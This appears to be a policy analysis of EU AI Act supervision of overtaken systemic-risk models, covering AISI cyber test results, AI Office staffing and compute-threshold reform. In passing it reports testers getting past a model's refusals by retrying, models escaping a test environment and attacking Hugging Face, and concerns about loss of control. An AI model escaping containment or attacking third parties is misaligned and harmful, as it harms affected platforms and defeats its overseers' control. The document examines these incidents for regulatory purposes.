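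Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They cite fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to find its weak points. Fuzzers have long found far more flaws than people can, and anyone can download them, yet they became standard tools for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes were less smooth, that teenagers could bring down major websites for a while, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended.

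This concession weakens the claim that defenders have adapted. A software company may have used AI to find and fix its vulnerabilities within weeks, while a small hospital may still be running its old system two years later. A provider that wants lighter duties because society has adapted should be able to name the defences that now exist, since the age of its model shows only that people had time to build them.

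### What the 2026 tests found

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides the most direct evidence on how quickly downloadable models match closed ones. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

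AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test models on. The networks also have no active defenders, so a good result doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

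These results support dropping some duties for a closed model that is two years behind, since attackers can probably download something better at hacking. They also support the opposing side's main point, because the capability became more dangerous as it spread. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

In 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* rated the marginal risk of open models for automated vulnerability detection as low and reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded with them. That rating would be hard to defend now, given what open models can do in AISI's tests.

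The lag varies by skill. A joint British and American evaluation used 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser to measure how far models could get in developing an exploit, a working method of attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the work. A closed model that competitors overtook a few months ago might therefore still be better at exploits than any model people can download. AISI warns that its cyber results don't apply to other capabilities, so they don't show how large the lag is in biology.

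### One capability, two years apart

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is a useful example because prices are available for both it and an open model that matches its level on AISI's short cyber tasks. The last column is a projection because two years have not yet passed since Opus 4.5 came out.

| | November 2025 | April 2026 | November 2027 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's customers | Anyone who can run DeepSeek V4-Pro | Anyone, with more models to choose from |
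| Control over misuse | Anthropic can monitor use, block users and withdraw the model | Nobody can withdraw the copies | Still nobody |
| Cost per task | $12.50 | $0.28 | Probably lower |
| Defences | Defenders can begin testing their systems with the model | Five months of preparation | Two years of preparation, probably very uneven |
| Effect of withdrawing Opus 4.5 | Attackers lose one of the best models | Attackers can switch to an open one | Almost none |

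By AISI's estimates at advertised prices, the open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse on the simulated network, but a buyer who only needs the short tasks has little reason to pay for Opus 4.5. Falling prices may therefore reduce the use of an old model if a newer one is cheaper.

Between November 2025 and April 2026, the danger from this level of hacking ability probably grew, because more people could use it at a lower price and without supervision. Anthropic could prevent a smaller share of that danger by supervising Opus 4.5. By November 2027 the danger may have fallen again, but only if organisations have fixed the weaknesses that such a model can find. Testing a hospital's network would help with that much more than further testing of Opus 4.5, which would help very little.

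### Different end dates for different duties

The duty to protect a model's weights has the clearest end point, because the Code already lifts its security measures once people can download a stronger model. Google DeepMind had a similar rule in its September 2025 framework. The Code compares individual versions of models, so a provider should compare the downloadable model with its own most capable version, including any internal version without safeguards. The security measures should still apply if only closed models have overtaken the provider's model, because a thief can't download those.

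Repeated in-depth evaluations could reasonably end at about the same time, if the freely available model is at least as strong in each dangerous field. The provider should still run a shorter test when a new tool or fine-tuning method might make the old model much more capable. If that test finds a large improvement, the provider should resume the full evaluations.

Loss of control needs separate treatment, because an attacker's ability to switch models is irrelevant when the danger comes from the model itself. Toner says her argument about adaptation applies only to misuse, because society has little experience of machines more capable than people. This is mainly a reason to test the newest models. But a company that gives an old model new powers, such as control over the company's servers, should test that arrangement regardless of the model's rank.

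A company that still offers a model should keep its safeguards in place for as long as people use it. A stronger free model doesn't help someone who receives dangerous medical advice from the old one. Keeping the safeguards is often inexpensive, because a provider can run the same filters on several models.

Incident reporting should probably last at least as long. Incident reports can give at least a partial picture of how often people misuse overtaken models, which laboratory tests can't, and a provider with no incidents has little to report. If a widely used old model went two years without a serious incident, the AI Office would have a good reason to accept lighter checks. If incidents increased after a new tool came out, the office could ask the provider for a fresh evaluation.

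## Supervising a growing number of models

AI Office staff have to read the incident reports on overtaken models and decide which need a new evaluation. The same staff supervise the newest models, which take far more of their time. If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP reaches the forecast median of 165 by the end of 2028, the office will need either more staff or a way to spend very little time on most of the models.

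### What one model asks of the AI Office

Supervision starts when a provider notifies the Commission of a model. An official checks the provider's compute estimate and reads any arguments against the classification. Rejecting those arguments takes more work than accepting them, because the Commission has to hear the provider first.

Once a model is in the class, its provider also sends incident reports, and signatories of the Code of Practice send Model Reports and updates. An incident can raise a legal question that comes before the technical ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that described enforcement in this case as unclear, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

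According to Mondaq, the Commission can formally request information if the documents leave questions open, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. An evaluation is probably the most expensive of these steps because testers need access to the model, computing power and expertise in the specific risk.

Outside complaints can also add to the AI Office's workload. Companies that build on a model have a legal right to complain to the office about the model's provider. The Commission has also opened separate tools for complaints and whistleblowing, according to The Brussels Times. A complaint about a two-year-old model may take as long to investigate as one about a new one.

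### Staff and budget

The AI Office has about 145 staff, but most of them don't supervise models. The European Commission says the office's six units include ones for robotics, health and innovation policy. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in a parliamentary answer that over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff were in the AI Safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

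The number of people who work on the most advanced models may be slightly lower. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a Commission official for the total of 145 and a researcher named Touzet for an estimate of about 35 people working on the most powerful models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people.

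Just before enforcement began, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. If all 38 joined the existing safety unit, it would have nearly 80 staff. But 38 is close to the unit's existing size, so the report may describe the current team as a new one. In late September, the New York Times still counted about 40 people in the unit, so it is safer not to assume that the announced posts have been filled.

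It is unclear how much the office spends on evaluations or on contracts with outside testers.

A larger budget alone wouldn't be enough, because the office struggles to find technical experts. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay, or choose London or Paris over Brussels.

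### The Scientific Panel

The office can also call on the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to the European Commission. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, members can't have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence.

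The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office about systemic risk. At least half of the members plus one, currently 31, must support it. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it.

The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The expert leading the task needs the support of a third of the members (20 people) and has to explain why the panel can't do its work without the information. The office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

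An alert would be useful if a new tool suddenly made an overtaken model dangerous. However, the Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, and most of these experts have other jobs in academia. Getting 31 of them to examine an obscure old model on their own initiative could be difficult. No public record of a qualified alert appears to exist.

After its first meeting in the summer, the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that help improve AI. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Members discussed what their initial work should cover in five areas, including evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. The panel was therefore still planning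 much of its work nearly four months after enforcement began.

Its members had already helped with one investigation by contributing questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. The office asked both companies to list every instance of a model breaching containment, and to say whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result.

### New tasks from the 2026 amendment

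The amending regulation of July 2026 gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising, in addition to models, certain AI systems built on general-purpose models and AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the new powers to those of a competition authority. The office can inspect companies and make their promises to improve binding. Periodic penalties for a continuing breach can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

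For these systems, the office also enforces the labelling rules that took effect in August and the Act's prohibitions. Since 2 December, the prohibitions have included bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material. A scandal over fake images from a popular chatbot would need a quick response, whereas the risk assessment of an overtaken model can nearly always be postponed. The new tasks could therefore easily take time away from older models, even if the Commission never decides to give them lower priority.

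### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reported that it had done so that week. This supports Mätzler's date of 24 August for the first requests, rather than 29 August.

The Commission sent the safety requests to developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

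The copyright and transparency requests went to companies that had not published their training summaries or had not answered informal questions. Every provider has copyright and transparency duties, so a company that received a request doesn't necessarily have a systemic-risk model.

Accounts differ on how many companies received the requests. Euractiv and Mondaq report more than 30 for the copyright requests alone. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen says about 10 companies received the safety requests and about 20 the copyright requests. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* cites a Commission statement that more than 30 companies received requests in total. Virkkunen's figures add up to roughly that total, so Euractiv and Mondaq probably applied it to the copyright requests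 alone.

Sending these requests took little work compared with what may follow. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. If the company does reply, someone has to check the answers, and checking ten sets of security practices is a substantial job for a unit of 40.

### An illustrative workload

No published figure seems to exist for the staff time that one model requires. The estimate below uses invented staff days to illustrate how much of the total depends on overtaken models.

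| Task | Days a year for a model near the frontier | Days a year for an overtaken model |
|---|---|---|
| Notification and any rebuttal | 10 | 5 |
| Model Report and updates | 40 | 10 |
| Incident reports | 20 | 5 |
| Requests for information | 30 | 5 |
| Evaluation by the Commission | 100 | 5 |
| **Total** | **200** | **30** |

The five evaluation days per overtaken model are an average, and they would allow one full 100-day evaluation for every 20 such models.

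The estimate assumes that 15 models a year are near the frontier, in line with the forecast of 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. All other models above the line count as overtaken. Each member of staff works 200 days a year and spends half of them supervising individual models, with the rest going to guidance, new tests, training and management. The number of staff needed is then:

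staff = (15 × 200 + overtaken models × 30) ÷ 100

The three cases use the median forecast for the end of 2028 and the two ends of its 90% interval.

| Case | Models above the line | Overtaken models | Staff days without overtaken models | Staff days with them | Staff needed without them | Staff needed with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 103 | 88 | 3,000 | 5,640 | 30 | 56 |
| Middle | 165 | 150 | 3,000 | 7,500 | 30 | 75 |
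| High | 306 | 291 | 3,000 | 11,730 | 30 | 117 |

On these assumptions, a unit of 40 staff could supervise the models near the frontier but not the overtaken ones too. A unit of 78, with all the posts reported in July, could just about handle the work in the middle case. Overtaken models account for 60% of that work, even though each takes only 15% as much time as a model near the frontier.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an overtaken model takes 30 days a year. At 10 days, the middle case would need 45 staff, and at 60 days it would need 120. If the office gave all 165 models the full 200 days, it would need 330 people, more than twice its entire current staff.

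The model counts are also uncertain. They cover models worldwide, including some that developers never sold in the EU or have since withdrawn. If only half of the 150 overtaken models in the middle case were on the EU market, the office would need about 53 staff. But the forecast probably misses some modest models that attracted little attention.

The work will also arrive unevenly. Providers of legacy models could send many notifications and rebuttals in the few months before their August 2027 deadline. An annual average doesn't show this peak, and the Commission can't hire lawyers for only those months.

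### Ways to cope

The office could save a lot of time by supervising companies instead of individual models. The 33 models Epoch AI counted in mid-2025 came from only 12 developers, and a company's models often share security measures, incident procedures and filters. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) raised the idea of developer-focused governance. The Commission already seems to do this in part, since its safety questions concerned companies' general practices.

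A company-wide review can miss a problem with one old model, for example if the provider added better filters to its new models but never updated the old one. The office could reduce this risk by asking each provider for a single list of its systemic-risk models still in use and the safeguards on each. The review also wouldn't help with rebuttals, which the Commission has to decide separately for each model. As training gets cheaper, the number of companies with models above the line will probably grow too.

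Another option is for the office to spend most of its time on the strongest models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter on enforcement, recommends concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes her saying that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years".

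Triage should also take account of safeguards, number of users and recent incidents, because a weaker model with poor safeguards can be easier to misuse than a stronger one. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS against spending all enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, because headlines would then decide which risks get attention. A few random checks on overtaken models each year would help, since providers could not assume the office would never check old models.

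Low priority also doesn't give a provider legal certainty. Its duties continue even if the office has no time to check compliance, and a complaint or a serious incident could suddenly make its model a top priority.

The Code of Practice saves the office time because every signatory submits reports with broadly the same content. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, so the office has to assess its measures for Llama 3.1 405B individually. Even for signatories, most of the evidence comes from the provider. The Code also reduces reporting on older models, which lightens the office's workload but makes the office less likely to notice when one of them becomes more dangerous.

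Outside evaluators could do some of the testing. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. But if the evaluation could affect an expert's independence on another panel task, the Commission has to give that task to someone else. Virkkunen told TVN24 that evaluating models is becoming harder and needs a high level of expertise and enough time. Along with its August requests, the Commission sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

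Evaluations that providers arrange themselves save the office even more work, but an evaluator that depends on a provider for access and future contracts may be reluctant to criticise it. These evaluations would also cover few models that have fallen behind the frontier, because the Code exempts "similarly safe" models from outside evaluation.

The Commission could also let clearly overtaken models leave the class. If deciding a well-documented case took 25 days, and supervising the model would otherwise take 25 days a year after the initial notification, the decision would save as much time as it took within a year. This gives the Commission a practical reason to accept late arguments about a model's status. Raising the threshold would remove many models at once without individual decisions.

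### Criticism of the office's resources

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. The New York Times found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

Critics have also proposed staffing numbers. Touzet estimates, according to Dagens PS, that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), reporting on an open letter from eight think tanks, gives a target of 160 by 2030. In an undated opinion piece in European Business Review, an MEP who worked on the Act called for more than 200 staff in two of the office's units by the end of the following year.

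The Commission has answered concerns about the office's headcount by pointing to its expertise. In her parliamentary reply, Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides support. She added that once the office had its full powers, companies would have to comply with its requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the office's lead scientific adviser.

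Informal cooperation also helps. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express. This saved the office some investigative work, but also shows how much it relies on companies to report their own failures.

The August requests suggest that the office can act quickly with its current staff, but not that it can evaluate several advanced models a year. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a completed evaluation of any model. On the illustrative figures, the need for more than 100 staff depends largely on how many overtaken models stay in the class and how closely the office watches them. In the high case, the safety unit would have to nearly triple from 40 people by the end of 2028, and the Commission already struggles to fill technical posts.

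## Changing the threshold

The Commission could take most overtaken models out of the systemic-risk class at once by raising the 10^25 FLOP line. It doesn't need new legislation to do this, and France and Germany have asked for it. Choosing the new line is difficult because a higher one could also release some frontier models.

### The procedure

The Commission would use a delegated act, a measure that amends specified parts of a law. The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the steps:

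1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. They can block the act but not rewrite it.

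Providers of legacy models have to comply by 2 August 2027. To be sure a new threshold is in force by then, the Commission would need to adopt it by about mid-January 2027. Mid-April would be early enough if nobody extended the objection period. At fivefold growth a year, frontier compute increases by about half in three months and more than doubles in six, so the Commission should choose a threshold that allows for the delay.

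The Commission's power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time, though acts already in force would stay valid. Legislators amended Article 97 in July 2026 to add other powers but left this one in place.

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and supplement benchmarks and indicators. The Commission could clearly use this power to replace 10^25 with another number. Its power to drop compute altogether is more doubtful, because the treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law. Moving the duties from models to companies would almost certainly need new legislation.

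### Whether anyone could force a change

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts "when necessary", which gives it a duty but leaves it to judge when that duty arises. No court appears to have interpreted this combination in the AI Act.

The nearest precedent is probably *Sweden v Commission* (2015). The General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts on endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. But that law set a deadline of December 2013, which the Commission had plainly missed. Article 51(3) has no deadline, so a claimant would first have to prove that a change was necessary.

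The largest known training run used 50 times as much compute as the line requires, which is good evidence that the line no longer singles out the frontier. The Commission could answer that better algorithms, which the article also mentions, are a reason to lower the line. As long as experts disagree about whether to raise or lower it, a court would probably be reluctant to order a particular change. It would be less tolerant if the Commission refused to examine the question.

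A member state or Parliament could bring such a case without showing that the failure affects it individually. A company would struggle to do so, because a delegated act applies to everyone and isn't addressed to a particular company. France and Germany are therefore more realistic claimants than Meta or Mistral, but neither government appears to have sued.

### What the line was meant to do

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute lines as an "initial filter". A developer can estimate compute before training, and outsiders such as cloud companies can help verify it. Compute costs money, so a line mostly spares small developers. Heim and Koessler wanted the filter to show regulators which models might be dangerous and to make companies invest in understanding the risks. They opposed using compute alone to decide which safeguards a company ultimately needs.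 Precautionary safeguards could depend on compute, but a company should be able to remove them later if they proved unnecessary. The Act has no clear procedure for this when a model has been overtaken and its provider never contested its status.

Heim and Koessler also cited more efficient training as a reason to lower a threshold. Their reasons to raise one include evidence that the models above it pose little risk, and cheaper computing, which lets developers with fewer resources reach it.

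Whether the EU would need to raise or lower the threshold depends on what it is meant to track. It would have to rise to keep up with the frontier. If it tracked the capability that 10^25 FLOP produced in late 2023, it would have to fall to between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the efficiency estimates that Epoch AI cites. The Commission rejects a fixed level of capability in its Guidelines, so raising the threshold is more consistent with its position. In 2023 the threshold was about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, and half of Grok 4's estimated compute would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

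### A higher fixed number

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, released six studies on general-purpose models in October 2025. Fifteen outside experts worked closely with the AI Office on them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, reported that the studies could shape enforcement, but they don't represent the Commission's position.

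In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the line to 10^26 FLOP because the current one includes too many models, some of them from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the line to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The enforcement authority would review it twice a year, looking at how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved, and whether training has become more efficient. It would lower the line only as a last resort, since doing so could bring in many old models.

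If the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, GPT-4, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it, along with at least 19 of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gave a compute figure in mid-2025. Grok 3 would remain above it, despite its two-year lag.

A fixed number is the easiest design to plan around, because a developer only needs to know how much compute its own training run uses. It is also easy to stay just below it. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that developers might stop training early to avoid regulation and so release models that are more prone to errors. An unsigned 2025 industry submission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, argues that if every modification adds to the total, a developer just below the line has a reason to skip small safety improvements.

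Distillation is a bigger loophole. Because the parent model's compute doesn't count, a developer could train a student model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP from a much larger parent and stay below a 10^26 line. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This might expose false reports, but a distilled model below the line would still comply with the rule as written.

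The new number would also age quickly, since a tenfold increase makes up for only about 17 months of growth in frontier compute.

### A line that follows the largest run

Erben and colleagues also suggest a line that moves with the frontier, for example one order of magnitude below the largest known run:

threshold = compute of the largest known run ÷ 10

With Grok 4 as the largest run, this gives a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the fixed threshold they recommend. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the 17 months to December 2026 are long enough for the largest run to grow tenfold at the recent rate. That would put the largest run near 5 × 10^27 FLOP and the threshold near 5 × 10^26, so even Grok 3 would no longer be covered.

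The Commission may know the true figure better than the public does, because providers report their compute when they notify the Commission. But if it published a threshold at exactly a tenth of a confidential figure, anyone could work out the original, so rounding would help. Another option the study mentions is to use the growth trend across frontier models, so that one unusual run doesn't determine the result.

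This design would let overtaken models drop below the threshold as competitors train larger ones, and it would keep the number of new models near the line fairly steady. Companies would find it harder to plan around, because they can't know what their competitors will train next year. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a threshold every half-year for all models whose training starts in that period. A training run typically takes two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, who want regulators to consider developers' planning.

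A relative line gives the largest companies an odd incentive to do one enormous training run, because it would raise the line for every model, including the company's own smaller ones. The line would rise even if the company used its compute badly and the resulting model was no better than existing ones.

Article 97 also fits poorly with reviews every six months, because Parliament and Council scrutiny of one change could last until the next review. A delegated act containing the formula would avoid this, but no one has tested whether the Commission could let a formula change the threshold without adopting a new act each time.

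### Benchmarks beside or instead of compute

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another of the external studies, proposes measuring capability directly. According to its abstract in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, it applies principal components analysis to existing benchmarks. The method uses a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a few weighted combinations of the columns can capture most of the differences between models. Each model then gets a small number of scores, which a regulator can compare with those of the leading models.

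Epoch AI's index serves a similar purpose, so the table uses it to illustrate the effect. It compares the compute lines with a rule that covers every model within 10 index points of the leader in August 2026. The 10-point margin is hypothetical, and "in" means only that the rule would cover the model.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | A tenth of Grok 4 | Within 10 points of the leader |
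|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | In | Out | Out | Out |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | In | Out | In | Out |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | In | In | In | Out |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | In | In | In | Out |
| Kimi K3 | No public estimate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | In |

Only the benchmark rule releases all five overtaken models, and it covers Kimi K3 whatever its compute.

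A developer can forecast a model's test scores before training but can't measure them, so it might not know until shortly before release whether it has to comply. For this reason, Heim and Koessler exclude capability tests from the initial filter and use them afterwards to decide what a model needs. A provider could also lower its scores by testing without tools, limiting how long the model reasons, or postponing part of the fine-tuning. Someone also has to keep replacing outdated benchmarks.

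Industry groups have asked for versions of this design. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, wants the EU to revise its thresholds regularly and adopt a capability-based approach in the long term. The unsigned submission wants a capability test as an optional alternative to compute. Providers would presumably use the test only when it took their model out of the class, so it would not bring in capable models below the line.

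Using benchmarks alongside compute seems more promising. The Commission could keep the compute line and publish a gap in benchmark scores beyond which it would normally accept that a model is not at the frontier. Developers would still know before training whether they had to notify the Commission, and providers of overtaken models would know what evidence to send. Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to supplement benchmarks. The Commission could treat popular models separately. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, also in the collection, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model.

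### Tests for the developer, and the American lines

A law can also base safety duties on the size of the company. Developers above a certain size would have duties covering their general practices and their strongest models, and smaller developers would have fewer or none. Company size is weak evidence about any particular model, so a start-up with a frontier model could escape these duties, while an overtaken model from Meta would stay covered for as long as Meta was large. A company would know before training whether the law covered it, since it knows last year's revenue. It might try to avoid the duties by training models in a small subsidiary, unless the law counts the whole group.

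California combines this approach with a compute line. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a company-wide safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025 combined a 10^26 line with a test of training cost, but New York planned further amendments at the time, so the final text may differ.

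| | EU | California | New York, as signed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Money test | None | Revenue above $500 million, for the additional duties | Compute cost above $100 million |
| Models distilled from a larger one | Parent's compute doesn't count | No specific rule | Covered if the parent meets both tests |

Unlike the EU, California has a review date. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that the state's Department of Technology must assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, and they describe no similar duty in New York. California's legislators also acknowledged in the law that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" and might need further legislation.

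These laws make 10^26 convenient for companies that sell in both markets, but they are weaker evidence that it is the right threshold for the EU. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that American and EU regulators chose different thresholds without explaining why. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, had already used 10^26, with a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A separate biology threshold would help with one danger that a general compute threshold misses.

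### What governments asked for and what the Commission did

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Some safety experts also favoured revising it, including Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter and also wanted a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission promised to brief member states' representatives on its plans at the AI Board meeting on 18 September. It preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

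No public account of that briefing appears to exist. In October, Germany sent Brussels a list of requested changes, described in heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. By then Germany was asking for criteria that go beyond computing power. The list is probably the position paper of 23 October that Germany mentions in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

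That November, the think tank CERRE's paper *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) also recommended that the AI Office reconsider compute thresholds, because distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models make such thresholds a worse guide to risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.

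Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold. The July 2026 amendment, part of the simplification package, left it at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published a draft delegated act to change it since then.

### The case against 10^26

GPT-5 is the strongest example against raising the line. If outside analysts are right that it used less compute than GPT-4.5, a 10^26 FLOP line would have left the leading model of August 2025 without a presumption of systemic risk. In February 2025, the same line would have covered Grok 3 but probably not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored higher.

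Training after the main run explains part of this. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. On those figures, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with at least 10^26 while its official total hardly changed. The percentages are from 2024, before developers put so much effort into reasoning training, so this later training probably adds more compute now. The compute a model uses to answer questions doesn't count toward the total.

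Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if developers kept reusing the same base models and improving them with little extra compute. They saw no sign of this at the time, but the experts' project ended in June 2025, before GPT-5 came out.

Supporters of a higher line can correctly reply that the Commission could still designate a strong model below it under Annex XIII. But the Commission would have to find the model and justify a decision before any extra duties began, whereas under the current line the provider has to notify the Commission. With a higher line, the AI Office would spend less time on overtaken models and more on efficient new ones.

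These examples suggest that simply raising the threshold to 10^26 would be unwise unless the Commission is ready to designate models quickly. Most of the old models that a higher threshold would release are easy to identify by their benchmark scores, so the Commission could release them on that basis and keep the presumption for new models.

### What happens to models already in the class

Article 51(3) doesn't specify how a new threshold applies to models already covered by the old one. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a provider that had notified the Commission of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could argue that the presumption in Article 51(2) no longer applies to it. The Commission could answer that the model met the condition at the time of notification and has remained in the systemic-risk class since.

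The provider has the better argument about the presumption, because Article 51(2) applies when a model's compute "is greater than" the line, and after the change it no longer would be. But a model with high-impact capabilities still belongs to the class under Article 51(1)(a), whatever its compute, so the provider of a strong, efficient model could not stop complying just because the threshold had changed.

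The effect also depends on how the model entered:

- If the provider never contested the classification, it would have a good case for leaving, though still no procedure for confirming that it had left.
- If the Commission had rejected a rebuttal, the new line would be a substantial new fact, and the provider could ask for a fresh decision.
- If the Commission had designated the model under Annex XIII, the designation would stand. The provider could use the new line as a reason for reassessment, because recital 111 compares designated models with those that the set threshold captures.

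A provider facing a fine for a breach committed before the threshold was raised might argue that the more lenient rule should apply. The Commission could reply that the threshold rose because the frontier had advanced, and that this does not excuse ignoring the duties in 2026.

A short transitional rule could settle most of this:

When the new threshold takes effect, the Commission will stop treating models at or below it as systemic-risk models on the basis of their compute. The extra duties for models already notified will continue for three months, during which the Commission may designate any model that still meets the criteria in Annex XIII. Providers can still be fined for breaches committed before that period ends.

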